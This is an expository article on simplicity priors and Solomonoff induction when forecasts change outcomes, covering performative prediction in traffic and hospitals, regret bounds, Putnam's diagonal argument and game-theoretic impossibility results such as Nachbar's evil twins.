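# Simplicity priors when other agents anticipate the learner

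## Simplicity priors and worlds that react to the forecaster

A simplicity prior gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions more probability before the learner has seen any data. It is one answer to the problem of induction, which is how to predict the future from a finite record of the past when many hypotheses fit the record but disagree about what comes next. Versions of it appear in statistics, machine learning and the philosophy of science, where its older name is Occam's razor. The usual arguments for it concern things that forecasts do not affect, such as the motion of the planets. Forecasts do affect traffic, credit, elections and prices, because people see or guess the forecast and change what they do. Researchers disagree about whether a learner with a simplicity prior stays reliable in these cases, partly because they consider different reactions and partly because they define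 "reliable" differently.

The economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, illustrate the basic idea with a commuter who checks whether a bus runs in each of six consecutive twelve-hour periods. The commuter records 0 1 0 1 0 1, where 1 means a bus. One hypothesis is that the bus runs every second period, and another is that the record follows the binary digits of the fraction 43/128, which are 0101011 followed by zeros forever. Both fit all six observations. The alternating rule predicts 010101 for the next six periods, while the fraction predicts one more bus and no buses after that.

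A simplicity prior separates them by description length, the number of binary digits (bits) needed to write a hypothesis in some agreed language, such as a programming language. A hypothesis of length L gets a weight of 2 to the power −L. Suppose the alternating rule takes 10 bits and the fraction takes 20. The alternating rule then starts out 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. Both hypotheses predicted the six observations with certainty, so the observations don't change those odds. A bus in the seventh period would refute the alternating rule, however much more probable it was at the start. The Solomonoff mixture, an idealised predictor, applies this approach to all computable hypotheses, averaging them with more weight on shorter ones.

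A description is short only relative to a particular language. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that any two general-purpose languages agree on description lengths up to a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. But this constant can be arbitrarily large, so for any finite record, changing the language can reverse which hypothesis counts as simpler.

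### Why learners prefer short rules

Gilboa and Samuelson compare two learners facing an unknown deterministic process from a countable list of possibilities. One always predicts with the simplest theory that fits the data so far, while the other treats all fitting theories alike. The first learner eventually predicts perfectly, because only finitely many theories come before the true one in its ordering, and each of these either makes a mistake and is ruled out or keeps predicting correctly. The second does no better than chance. For every theory that fits, another fits equally well and predicts the opposite, so this learner can switch away from the true theory as easily as it arrived at it. Any ordering that puts only finitely many theories ahead of each one gives the first learner the same success, so the result doesn't require a special notion of simplicity.

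Statisticians know a related danger as overfitting, in which a flexible rule matches the accidents of a sample and then fails on new cases. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, builds a case for simplicity on the mathematical guarantees against it. Take a class of yes-or-no rules. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way; for straight lines dividing a plane, d is 3. Given m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the sample and the error rate on new cases differ by no more than a constant times

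√((d − log δ) / m)

for every rule in the class at once. The class of all polynomial curves has infinite d and comes with no such guarantee, and one can see why: it would have fitted any labels whatever, so a perfect fit is no evidence. A learner who still wants a rich supply of rules can arrange them in classes of growing complexity, give class n a weight w(n), and add a penalty that grows with d and with −log w(n) to the error on the sample. Halving the weight at each step makes the penalty a charge for complexity, much as in the bus example. Nothing in the argument requires the truth to be simple. It concerns what a learner has to do in order to have the guarantee.

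Low VC dimension is a form of simplicity that applies to a class of rules, and it differs from the shortness of a single rule. Sine waves with an adjustable frequency have a very short formula but infinite VC dimension. Limiting description length does limit VC dimension, however. Fewer than 2^(L+1) rules have descriptions of at most L bits, so the VC dimension of that collection cannot exceed L. A learner who uses only short descriptions therefore gets a low-capacity class.

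Both arguments assume that predictions do not affect the process that generates the data. Statistical learning theory assumes that the training examples and the new cases come independently from one fixed distribution. Gilboa and Samuelson do not require independent draws, but they stipulate that the process generating the data "does not depend on the agent's predictions". In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) find the same assumption throughout standard machine learning. Without it, these guarantees no longer apply as they stand, though this does not show that short rules fail.

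### Three grades of reaction

In a reacting environment, outcomes depend on what the learner predicts or on what others expect it to predict. The response law is the rule that gives the outcome, or its probability, for each possible prediction. Reactions fall into three grades, based on how much the people reacting need to know about the learner.

In the mildest case, people respond to a published forecast by a fixed rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation system names the fastest route, many drivers take it, and it stops being the fastest. The drivers act in their own interest, but they treat the forecast as information about the road and have no interest in changing the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a similar case in hospitals. A model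 flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. In principle, the forecaster can easily avoid such reactions by keeping the forecast private.

People react strategically when they act to change the forecast itself. A loan applicant who knows that a bank's model rewards certain payment patterns adopts them, whether or not they make repayment more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms to get follow-up care. These people need some knowledge of how the model turns facts into forecasts, and they weigh the benefit of a better score against the money and effort needed to get it. Their behaviour may still follow a law, but the law is longer because its input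 is the whole model instead of a single published number, and because it changes when their aims or the required money and effort change.

In the most extreme cases, agents model the learner and act before it issues a forecast. Suppose a delivery firm runs its own copy of a navigation app's model overnight, predicts that the app will call a certain road clear at eight, and fills the road with vans at half past seven. Keeping the forecast private would not help, since the firm never needed to see it. Gilboa and Samuelson consider a malevolent "Fate" that computes the learner's next prediction and then produces something else, luring the learner into believing that the world is simple. They call such an environment a simplicity trap. They offer modest protection against it by having the learner choose among theories at random once its success rate falls noticeably below one half, which holds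 its long-run score near that of a coin toss.

### A road that empties when the app says it is full

A small model of the mildest grade makes the issue concrete. Each morning a navigation app publishes a forecast p of the congestion on a road, on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed). Drivers avoid roads that they expect to be busy, and actual congestion turns out to be

y = 0.9 − b·p

where b measures how strongly drivers react. If b were 0, the forecast would have no effect and congestion would be 0.9 every day. With b = 0.6, raising the forecast by 0.1 lowers the traffic by 0.06. The forecast is self-defeating: predicting congestion makes congestion less likely. Real drivers are noisier than a straight line, but the form is the one that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use in general, with the outcome written as a function of the forecast.

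Suppose that the app's engineers are testing different versions of their model, so that the forecasts jump about from day to day.

| Day | Forecast p | Actual congestion y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

An analyst who has only the last column sees no pattern in 0.72, 0.42, 0.84, 0.54, 0.63, 0.36, because the forecasts that drove the traffic are missing. The best available description is little more than the list itself, which takes about six bits a day at two decimal places, or more than 2,000 bits for a year. With the forecasts included, the whole year's traffic follows from two numbers, a multiplication and a subtraction. That description stays the same length however many days it covers, so a simplicity prior soon favours it heavily.

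The learner needs p in its data, but sometimes that is not enough. If the app shows 0.50 every morning, congestion is always 0.60, and "y = 0.6" fits perfectly. So do "0.9 − 0.6p" and "0.7 − 0.2p", but the constant is shorter, so a simplicity prior picks it. When the app first shows 0.80, congestion drops to 0.42 and the constant rule misses by 0.18, which is b times the change in the forecast. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. When a learner ignores the forecast and the forecasting model then changes, the extra loss grows with the square of the strength of the reaction and with the average squared gap between old and new forecasts. For squared error, the extra loss equals the product of these two quantities, here 0.36 × 0.09, or 0.0324.

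The same problem arises if the forecasts vary but follow mechanically from something else, such as rainfall. The data then can't show whether drivers are avoiding the rain or the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify conditions under which the two effects can be separated. The most obvious is random variation in the forecasts. Coarse forecasts can also help. If the app displays only "light" or "heavy", two nearly identical mornings on either side of the cut-off get different labels, and the difference in traffic shows how drivers react to the forecast. The effects can also be separated when the forecasting formula is much more complex than the direct effect of the weather, because the complex part of the traffic pattern must then have come through the forecast. All of these methods require a record of what the app displayed.

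Real navigation services work somewhat like this toy example. Wang (2026), in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*, reports that Google Maps forecasts traffic from live user data as well as historical records, so drivers' responses to earlier advice can feed into later forecasts. *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, an older paper on route-choice experiments, describes drivers' reactions to recommendations as a bigger obstacle to forecasting than the complexity of traffic itself. More recently, Google researchers rerouted a small portion of drivers in ten US cities, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report that routing that took the whole network into account made the network more efficient. This establishes that an app's output affects real traffic, but not that the response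 is linear or stays the same from year to year.

### Three senses of "reliable"

A learner can be reliable in that it finds the response law, that its forecasts match outcomes, or that the decisions people base on its forecasts turn out well. The first two mostly occur together when forecasts don't affect outcomes, but when they do, any of the three can fail while another holds.

An app can forecast correctly without learning the law that relates congestion to its forecast. With b = 0.6, only the fixed point p = 0.9/(1 + b) = 0.5625 is still correct after every driver has reacted to it. An app that settles on this forecast, perhaps by repeatedly retraining on recent traffic, is right every morning. But its data also fit the false belief that congestion is 0.5625 regardless of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such fixed points to echo chambers, because the data collected there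 never count against the model.

The reverse happens when drivers respond with a jump. Suppose congestion is 0.2 whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. This law is very short, and a learner can work it out in a few days. Yet no single forecast comes true, because high forecasts produce low congestion and low forecasts produce high congestion. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who randomises can still make forecasts and outcomes agree on average, across a chosen set of checks, even when the law has jumps. This agreement may be worth little, since the paper also shows that forecasts can pass every such check and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

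The accuracy of a forecast doesn't determine whether the decisions based on it are good. When a hospital prevents a readmission it predicted, it makes its own forecast false, but the outcome is good. A navigation app can describe traffic correctly and still cause harm. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways.

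*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted, and the gap in survival between the two groups widens. The model now appears at least as good as before on the usual measure, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. The paper also examines calibration, the property that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. In its setting, a model that is well calibrated both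 before and after doctors start using it has left the pattern of outcomes unchanged, and was therefore no use for deciding whom to treat.

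## The view that a broad simplicity prior can learn any lawful reaction

Drivers who avoid a road because an app calls it busy follow some process, and if a computer could in principle simulate that process, then a program for it exists. A prior that gives every program some weight therefore already allows for the drivers' reaction, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats hypotheses, models and environments as the same thing for learning purposes. Each is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation given all the earlier ones. These probabilities stay the same for a fair coin, but they change with every card drawn from a deck, and they can also change with what a crowd has read.

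### The Solomonoff mixture

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, turned this idea into a predictor in 1964. Write the observations as a string x of zeros and ones, and let μ_i(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to x. The mixture averages these probabilities:

ξ(x) = w(1)·μ_1(x) + w(2)·μ_2(x) + w(3)·μ_3(x) + …

The weights w(i) are all positive and add up to at most 1. In Solomonoff's version the weight is 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest program. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Hypotheses that gave x a high probability count for more in this ratio, so the mixture learns without a separate learning rule.

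Some programs on the list run forever without producing another symbol, and no general method can identify and remove them all. Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, kept them on the list. The mixture's predictions are still incomputable, and Sterkenburg (2018) argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument rules out any mechanical predictor this general.

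### Consistency and regret

By the consistency theorem, if some hypothesis μ on the list generates the data, then with probability 1 the mixture's probabilities for the next outcome converge to μ's. For deterministic laws, Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, also bounds the total error. The probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong outcomes, summed over an infinite future, total at most K times the natural logarithm of 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the law. For a law with a 70-bit program, the total is below 49.

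The regret bound does without the assumption that the truth is on the list. It uses log loss, the penalty in bits for giving low probability to what happened: 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and in general minus its logarithm to base 2. Over a run of outcomes the probabilities multiply and the losses add, so the mixture's total loss on x is −log ξ(x). Regret against hypothesis i is this total minus the total loss of i:

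regret = −log ξ(x) + log μ_i(x) = log [μ_i(x) / ξ(x)]

No term in the sum that defines ξ(x) is negative. Dropping all of them except the one for i therefore leaves ξ(x) ≥ w(i)·μ_i(x), and putting this into the fraction gives

regret ≤ log [μ_i(x) / (w(i)·μ_i(x))] = −log w(i)

The bound holds for every string. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) even let an adversary choose the data.

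Neither result needs a stationary world, one whose rules stay the same over time. This is an advantage over the guarantees from statistical learning theory. A hypothesis in the mixture can use the whole history and can also include a date. Suppose drivers ignore an app for 1,000 days and then start to react. Writing the date into the program adds roughly 17 bits, plus a constant, by Hutter's formula for the complexity of whole numbers.

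### A reaction rule that costs twenty bits

Suppose a plain law of traffic has weight 2^−50, and the same law with a reaction rule attached has weight 2^−70 because the rule makes the program 20 bits longer. Suppose also that data from before the app's launch, when the two laws made the same predictions, have eliminated every other hypothesis. The plain law is then 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as the law with the reaction rule.

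After the launch, the reacting law assigns each day's outcome twice the probability that the plain law does. Each outcome is therefore one bit of evidence for the reacting law, and the odds of the plain law against the reacting law halve each day.

| Days since launch | Odds, plain law to reacting law | Regret since launch against the reacting law, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0 |
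| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 19.0 |
| 30 | 1 to 1,024 | 20.0 |

The learner's regret grows by about one bit a day for nearly three weeks, while it still assigns the plain law a higher probability. Once the odds are even, its regret can grow by at most one more bit, however long it keeps forecasting. Eliminating the other hypotheses before the launch had already added about 50 bits, which brings the total to the 70 that the bound allows.

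### Why the forecasts must be in the data

The rule "congestion is 0.9 minus 0.6 times the forecast" is short only for a program that can read the forecast. Without a record of the forecasts, a program would have to run the learner to work out what it had predicted. No program can do that if the learner is the Solomonoff mixture, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can even approach the mixture's predictions steadily from below. The reaction might therefore be lawful and still match no computable hypothesis. The regret bound would hold against every computable hypothesis, but the reaction rule would not be one of them. Giving the hypotheses a record of the displayed forecasts makes the rule computable, so the bound then covers it.

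It also matters how the mixture receives the forecasts. The obvious way is to alternate forecasts and outcomes in one sequence and have the mixture predict all of it. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) studies sequences of this kind, in which inputs alternate with labels. The mixture's error on the labels still shrinks to zero, but for some sequences of inputs the errors add up to infinity, even when the label is always 0. A hypothesis about the whole sequence has to account for the inputs as well as the labels, and the inputs may be far more complicated.

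The problem disappears if hypotheses take the inputs as given and supply probabilities only for the labels. For any inputs, the total error is then at most k times the natural logarithm of 2, plus a constant, where k is the length of the program for the labels alone. The input sequences that cause the problem are all incomputable, but they still matter because the mixture's own forecasts are incomputable too, and the theorem doesn't settle whether those forecasts are harmless. It is therefore safer to take the forecasts as given inputs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) sets up the mixture this way for learners that act, and publishing a forecast is an action. Each hypothesis takes the learner's actions as input, and no observation may depend on later actions.

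In this set-up, the theorems cover only the prediction a learner makes after it knows which number was displayed, not the displayed number itself. An app that has learned the road's law and displays 0.80 can correctly predict that congestion will be 0.42, but drivers have already seen 0.80. To display a number that comes true, the app needs a fixed point of the law, meaning a number that leads to congestion of exactly that level when displayed. A law with a jump may not have one.

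### What the bound leaves open

A ceiling on total regret allows the losses to come at any time. If each day favoured the reacting law by a hundredth of a bit, the odds would take 2,000 days to become even. A reaction that starts on day 1,000 causes no losses before then, but the learner does not expect it when it comes. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* derives a limit on how often the mixture's probability can miss the true one by more than a given margin. For a law of weight 2^−70 and a margin of 0.1, the limit is about 4,850 expected misses, equal to 13 years of daily forecasts, and the misses could fall on any days.

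Log loss also doesn't measure harm. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a share-price forecast can be off by a fraction of a cent and still be useful, while an error of a few dollars can be hugely costly. Hutter does prove a bound for decisions, with any losses on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows that someone who decides by the mixture does almost as well in the long run as someone who knows the true probabilities. But the proof assumes "that the action itself does not influence the environment", which is false when the environment reacts to the action.

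The theorems also apply only to the course of events that actually occurred. An app that always displays 0.50 collects no evidence about how drivers react. The mixture's odds then stay at a million to one in favour of the plain law, and it incurs no regret from this choice. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) includes this restriction in the convergence result for acting learners, which states that predictions approach the truth for the policy that the learner follows.

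Another weakness of regret is that it scores the rival predictor on outcomes the rival did not influence. Suppose the app displays 0.80 every day and congestion is always 0.42. A rival that always predicts 0.42 gets a perfect score, but if the app had displayed 0.42, congestion would have been 0.648. A rival that always predicts 0.5625 scores worse, even though it would have been right if the app had displayed its prediction. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proposes policy regret as a remedy, which compares the learner's loss with the loss the rival would have incurred from the reactions to its own choices.

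This standard is much harder to meet because an adversary with unlimited memory can punish a first move forever. The paper proves that, against such adversaries, no learner who sees only the results of its own choices can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Guarantees are possible if the adversary remembers only a limited number of rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes limited memory and calls ordinary regret inadequate for adversaries who adapt.

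### Which language, and which learner

The weights all depend on the programming language, because description length does. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic operations, the second program can be shorter, and a learner who uses that language will expect a one. The length of a reaction rule also depends on the language. A language that had "respond to the forecast" as a basic operation might express the rule in 2 bits. An awkward language might take 500, and it would then take 500 days for the odds to become even, instead of 20.

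*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the usual reply that changing the language changes the regret bound only by a constant. In a 2006 paper, Hutter counts 100, and perhaps even 2^30, as a reasonable size for such a constant. At one bit a day, 2^30 bits would take almost three million years. Defenders also reply that different versions of the mixture come to agree as data accumulate. Neth accepts this for the ideal mixtures but shows that it can fail for computable approximations, the only versions anyone could run.

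A better reply is to give the learner what people already know. Hutter suggests supplying this knowledge as an extra input, so that a hypothesis counts as simple if it has a short description given that knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues develop this into an "information vantage point", which includes every file, web page and programming language that the learner can consult. They prove that a rival can beat the mixture only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks, up to a constant. Given the research on route choice, a learner would need only a short description of the drivers' reaction rule, but it would still need a long one for a trading firm's secret new strategy.

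Practical learners search much smaller classes of hypotheses. A regression of traffic on weather and day of the week doesn't include the forecast as an input, so in effect it gives the reaction rule a weight of zero. The bound is then infinite, and the regression can't learn the rule from any amount of data. Many learners also save computation by picking the single best hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, by Poland and Hutter, shows that this makes the bound on convergence exponentially larger. For a weight of 2^−70, it would be on the order of 2^70 instead of 70.

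Some evidence suggests that large AI systems come closer to the ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues cite neural networks trained to imitate the mixture using the output of random programs, and language models that pick up new patterns within a single text. They leave open whether such networks favour short programs in general. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a way to predict sequences efficiently, assuming it is feasible to estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence within a time limit.

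### Does simplicity do any of the work?

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter raises a doubt that would remain even if someone could run the mixture. The proof of the regret bound requires only that w(i) be greater than zero and doesn't use the program's length. If the two weights in the traffic example were exchanged, so that the longer law got 2^−50 and the shorter one 2^−70, both theorems would still hold, with the two ceilings exchanged. In Sterkenburg's view, the mixture is reliable because it includes everything computable, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. The advice to approximate the mixture then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. It also doesn't single out any method, since for every computable predictor there is some language in which that predictor counts as an approximation to the mixture.

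Hutter's 2006 paper contains an answer to the exchanged weights. For every hypothesis, any other weighting that a program can compute can improve on the regret bound from 2^−K by at most the length of that program, plus a constant. The exchanged weights lower the bound for the reacting law by 20 bits, but a program that computes them has to specify that law, which offsets the improvement. So no weighting with a short description does much better than the simplicity prior. This is weaker than claiming that simple laws are more likely to be true. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly claim only that no realistic alternative will predict substantially better than the mixture, without promising that the mixture will predict accurately.

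## The view that a learner cannot predict agents who are predicting it

The regret bound for the Solomonoff mixture covers any reaction that a program can compute. But people who react to a learner are often trying to predict it, and each side's forecast can then make the other's wrong. Logicians and game theorists have proved theorems about this problem. Some assume an opponent whose only aim is to make the learner wrong, while others assume only ordinary self-interest.

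### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam attacked the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of induction that would work everywhere. Putnam required that such a method eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer be able to carry it out. No method can meet both requirements, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof.

For any computable learner that gives a probability for the next symbol in a string of zeros and ones, a program can generate a string that the learner predicts badly. Before each symbol, the program runs the learner on the string so far. It writes 1 if the learner gives 1 a probability of 0.5 or less, and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore assigns a probability of at most one half to every symbol that appears, so its log loss is at least one bit per round and its forecasts never converge on the truth. The string is still computable,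 because anyone with the learner's code can generate it. A rival that runs the same program predicts the string perfectly, so the learner's regret against that rival grows without limit.

Suppose the learner uses Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (ones so far + 1)/(symbols so far + 2). The forecast starts at 1/2, so the procedure writes 1. The forecast rises to 2/3, so the procedure writes 0. This returns the forecast to 1/2, and the cycle repeats. The learner therefore fails forever on 101010…, a very simple pattern. A learner that also considered alternating patterns would soon predict this string, but the procedure would produce a different string for that learner. The program for the string is always the learner's own program plus a short instruction to do the opposite, so the string is simple whenever the learner is.

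The argument assumes that whoever produces the outcomes has the learner's code and enough computing time to run it before acting. It doesn't show that anything in the world meets these requirements. Planets don't, but a delivery firm that runs a copy of a navigation app's model overnight does.

The proof doesn't apply to the mixture itself, because the mixture is incomputable, but that also means nobody can run it. Anyone who approximates it has to decide when to stop calculating and issue a forecast. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make the decision, the approximation isn't a usable method.

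### An environment that contradicts the mixture

The same construction can target the Solomonoff mixture itself. An "anti-Occamian" environment feeds the string so far to the mixture, then outputs whichever symbol the mixture assigns lower probability. This environment is mathematically well defined, and the mixture incurs a loss of at least one bit in every round.

However, no program could be this environment. Suppose a 70-bit program produced the string. As a hypothesis in the mixture, that program would predict every symbol with certainty and lose nothing, so the regret bound would limit the mixture's total loss to 70 bits. But the mixture loses at least one bit per round, so it would exceed this limit by round 71. A longer program leads to the same contradiction after more rounds.

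A simplicity prior gives no weight to the rule "do the opposite of the mixture", even though its description is very short, because the prior assigns weight to programs and no program carries out that rule. A more powerful mixture, with access to a device that reveals which programs halt, could include such rules and learn them. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal argument then applies to this more powerful mixture, and to those at every higher level.

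If people, firms and AI systems are all computable, none of them can keep contradicting the ideal mixture's predictions. But any learner that competes with them is also computable, and whichever side can simulate the other has the advantage.

### Knowing the response law is not enough

In Putnam's argument, the learner doesn't know how the outcomes depend on its forecasts, but knowing this would not necessarily help. Suppose a road jams (y = 1) exactly when an app announces a jam probability p below 0.5, and stays clear (y = 0) otherwise. As in the earlier case of drivers who respond with a jump, no announcement can be correct, even if the app's engineers know this rule perfectly, because every p differs from the outcome by at least 0.5.

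The best they can do is announce 0.5, which gives a loss of one bit every day, the same as forecasting a coin toss. Someone who reads the announcement first can predict the road without error.

The law has no fixed point because the jam probability jumps. Suppose instead that it falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Announcing 0.5 is then correct, because it produces a jam half the time. Any law under which the jam probability changes continuously with p has a fixed point. At p = 0 the jam probability cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. In this example a small change in the announcement makes it wrong, since announcing 0.49 instead of 0.50 makes a jam certain. The engineers could also randomise their announcements, but forecasts and outcomes would then agree only on average.

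Perfectly rational opponents naturally produce jumps in behaviour. A driver who always takes the route he expects to be faster will switch when his usual road goes from one second faster than the alternative to one second slower.

### Rational players and the grain of truth

Game theorists study agents who pursue their own payoffs rather than trying to spoil anyone's forecasts. In a repeated game, the same players choose actions round after round and see each other's past actions. A strategy specifies the probability of each action after every possible history. Each player starts with a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it by Bayes's rule, and plays a best response, which is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies.

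In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players' forecasts become accurate if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Their play then approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer called the condition on the priors a grain of truth, and it plays the same role as the positive weight in the regret bound. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls the theorem particularly impressive because the players never have to experiment to learn.

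The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* explains that, under the theorem, forecasts become accurate only for the course of play that occurs. A player can remain wrong forever about how the opponent would answer a move that nobody makes. Patient players can also sustain very many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one they will reach.

The grain of truth is also hard to guarantee because the strategy a prior has to include is itself a best response to another player's prior. In matching pennies, A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin whose bias never changes, and gives some weight to every possible bias. After almost any history, one side of the coin looks better to A, so A plays heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. B does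 the same. Neither is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, so each is using a strategy the other has ruled out. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as if each player were sure of being the more sophisticated one.

The problem may recur with a wider prior. *Belief Learning* notes that if both players expect an opponent who remembers at most k rounds, the best response requires a memory of more than k rounds.

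### Evil twins

Nachbar proved in 1997, and more generally in a paper published in 2005, that this happens in a large class of games. Consider the set of strategies that each player regards as possible for the other. It would be natural to want these sets to have the following properties:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the other.
- Consistency: each player has a best response to their own beliefs that belongs to the set the opponent considers possible.
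- Diversity: if a set contains a strategy, then both players' sets contain simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.

Nachbar proved that no beliefs in these games satisfy all three conditions. Let s be any strategy that B considers possible for A in matching pennies. Its "evil twin" is a strategy for B that, like Putnam's procedure against a learner, performs the same calculation as s and then plays the opposite side. By diversity, A considers the twin possible. By learnability, if A plays s and B plays the twin, A comes to predict B's moves. But A would then see that s loses every round, while tossing a fair coin would break even, so s cannot be a best response to A's beliefs. This holds for every strategy that B considers possible for A, so A's best response must be one that B considers impossible.

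The theorem applies to simplicity priors. Nachbar shows that the set of all computable strategies, meaning those a computer program can carry out, is diverse. The set is also learnable, because programs can be numbered in a list and a prior can give each of them some weight, as a simplicity prior does. Consistency must therefore fail. In games like matching pennies, no computable strategy is a best response to a simplicity prior over computable strategies, so two perfectly rational players with such priors would each use a strategy missing from the other's list. The theorem also rules out consistency for players who randomise and for players who only come within a small margin of the best payoff.

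This problem does not arise in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best in any single round whatever the other player does, so impatient players have a best response that doesn't depend on their forecasts. For patient players, Nachbar's proof requires a game in which predictable players do worse than they could by randomising. In matching pennies with a stake of one dollar, a player whose move the opponent can foresee loses a dollar, while one who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average.

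The theorem shows that a theorist cannot build a model with all three properties, but it doesn't show that players fail to learn. *Belief Learning* gives the example of fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent's past frequencies will continue. Variants of this rule violate consistency and still converge to equilibrium in many games.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strong. Players need to predict only the play that results when everyone is optimising, and an evil twin often harms itself. In a game where both players gain by choosing different actions, a twin that copies A forever also earns nothing, so a rational B would not do this. Norman proves that Bayesian learning is possible in many such coordination games. In matching pennies, however, the twin, which Norman calls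 an "evil genius", profits from making A lose, so the impossibility remains.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends the positive results to agents built on language models. Because such agents don't calculate exact best responses, Kang models them as drawing a guess about the opponent from their updated beliefs and acting on it, and proves that their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Simulations of five repeated games with a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, agreed with the theory. But the proof assumes a grain of truth and excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, where players gain by outguessing each other.

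### Matching pennies with private tastes

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether a cleverly chosen prior or a non-Bayesian method might succeed. Foster and Young prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that for some games no learning rule succeeds.

They illustrate the problem with a version of matching pennies played for prizes. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone; if both show tails, a milk shake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke; if A shows tails and B heads, a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes the prizes or minds paying for them. Suppose each cares only about the current round. After ten rounds, A's record is HTTHHHTHTH and B's is THTHTHTHTH. Each must now choose heads or tails for round 11.

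B has alternated so far, so A might predict tails and play tails to match. But if B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Any other definite plan has the same problem, because A will match any move it can predict and B will avoid doing so. For both to forecast well, at least one player must randomise, and the other must know the odds.

A perfectly rational player randomises only when the two choices are exactly equally good. Suppose that the record leads B to give A a 0.127 probability of playing heads. If u stands for the value B places on each result, B is indifferent only if

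0.127·u(buy cone) + 0.873·u(eat chips) = 0.127·u(drink coke) + 0.873·u(buy shake)

where the left side is the expected value of heads and the right side that of tails. Suppose that buying either treat costs B one unit of satisfaction and that the chips are worth one unit. The coke would then have to be worth exactly 1,619/127 units, or about 12.75. If it were worth slightly more, B would play tails for certain, and if slightly less, heads.

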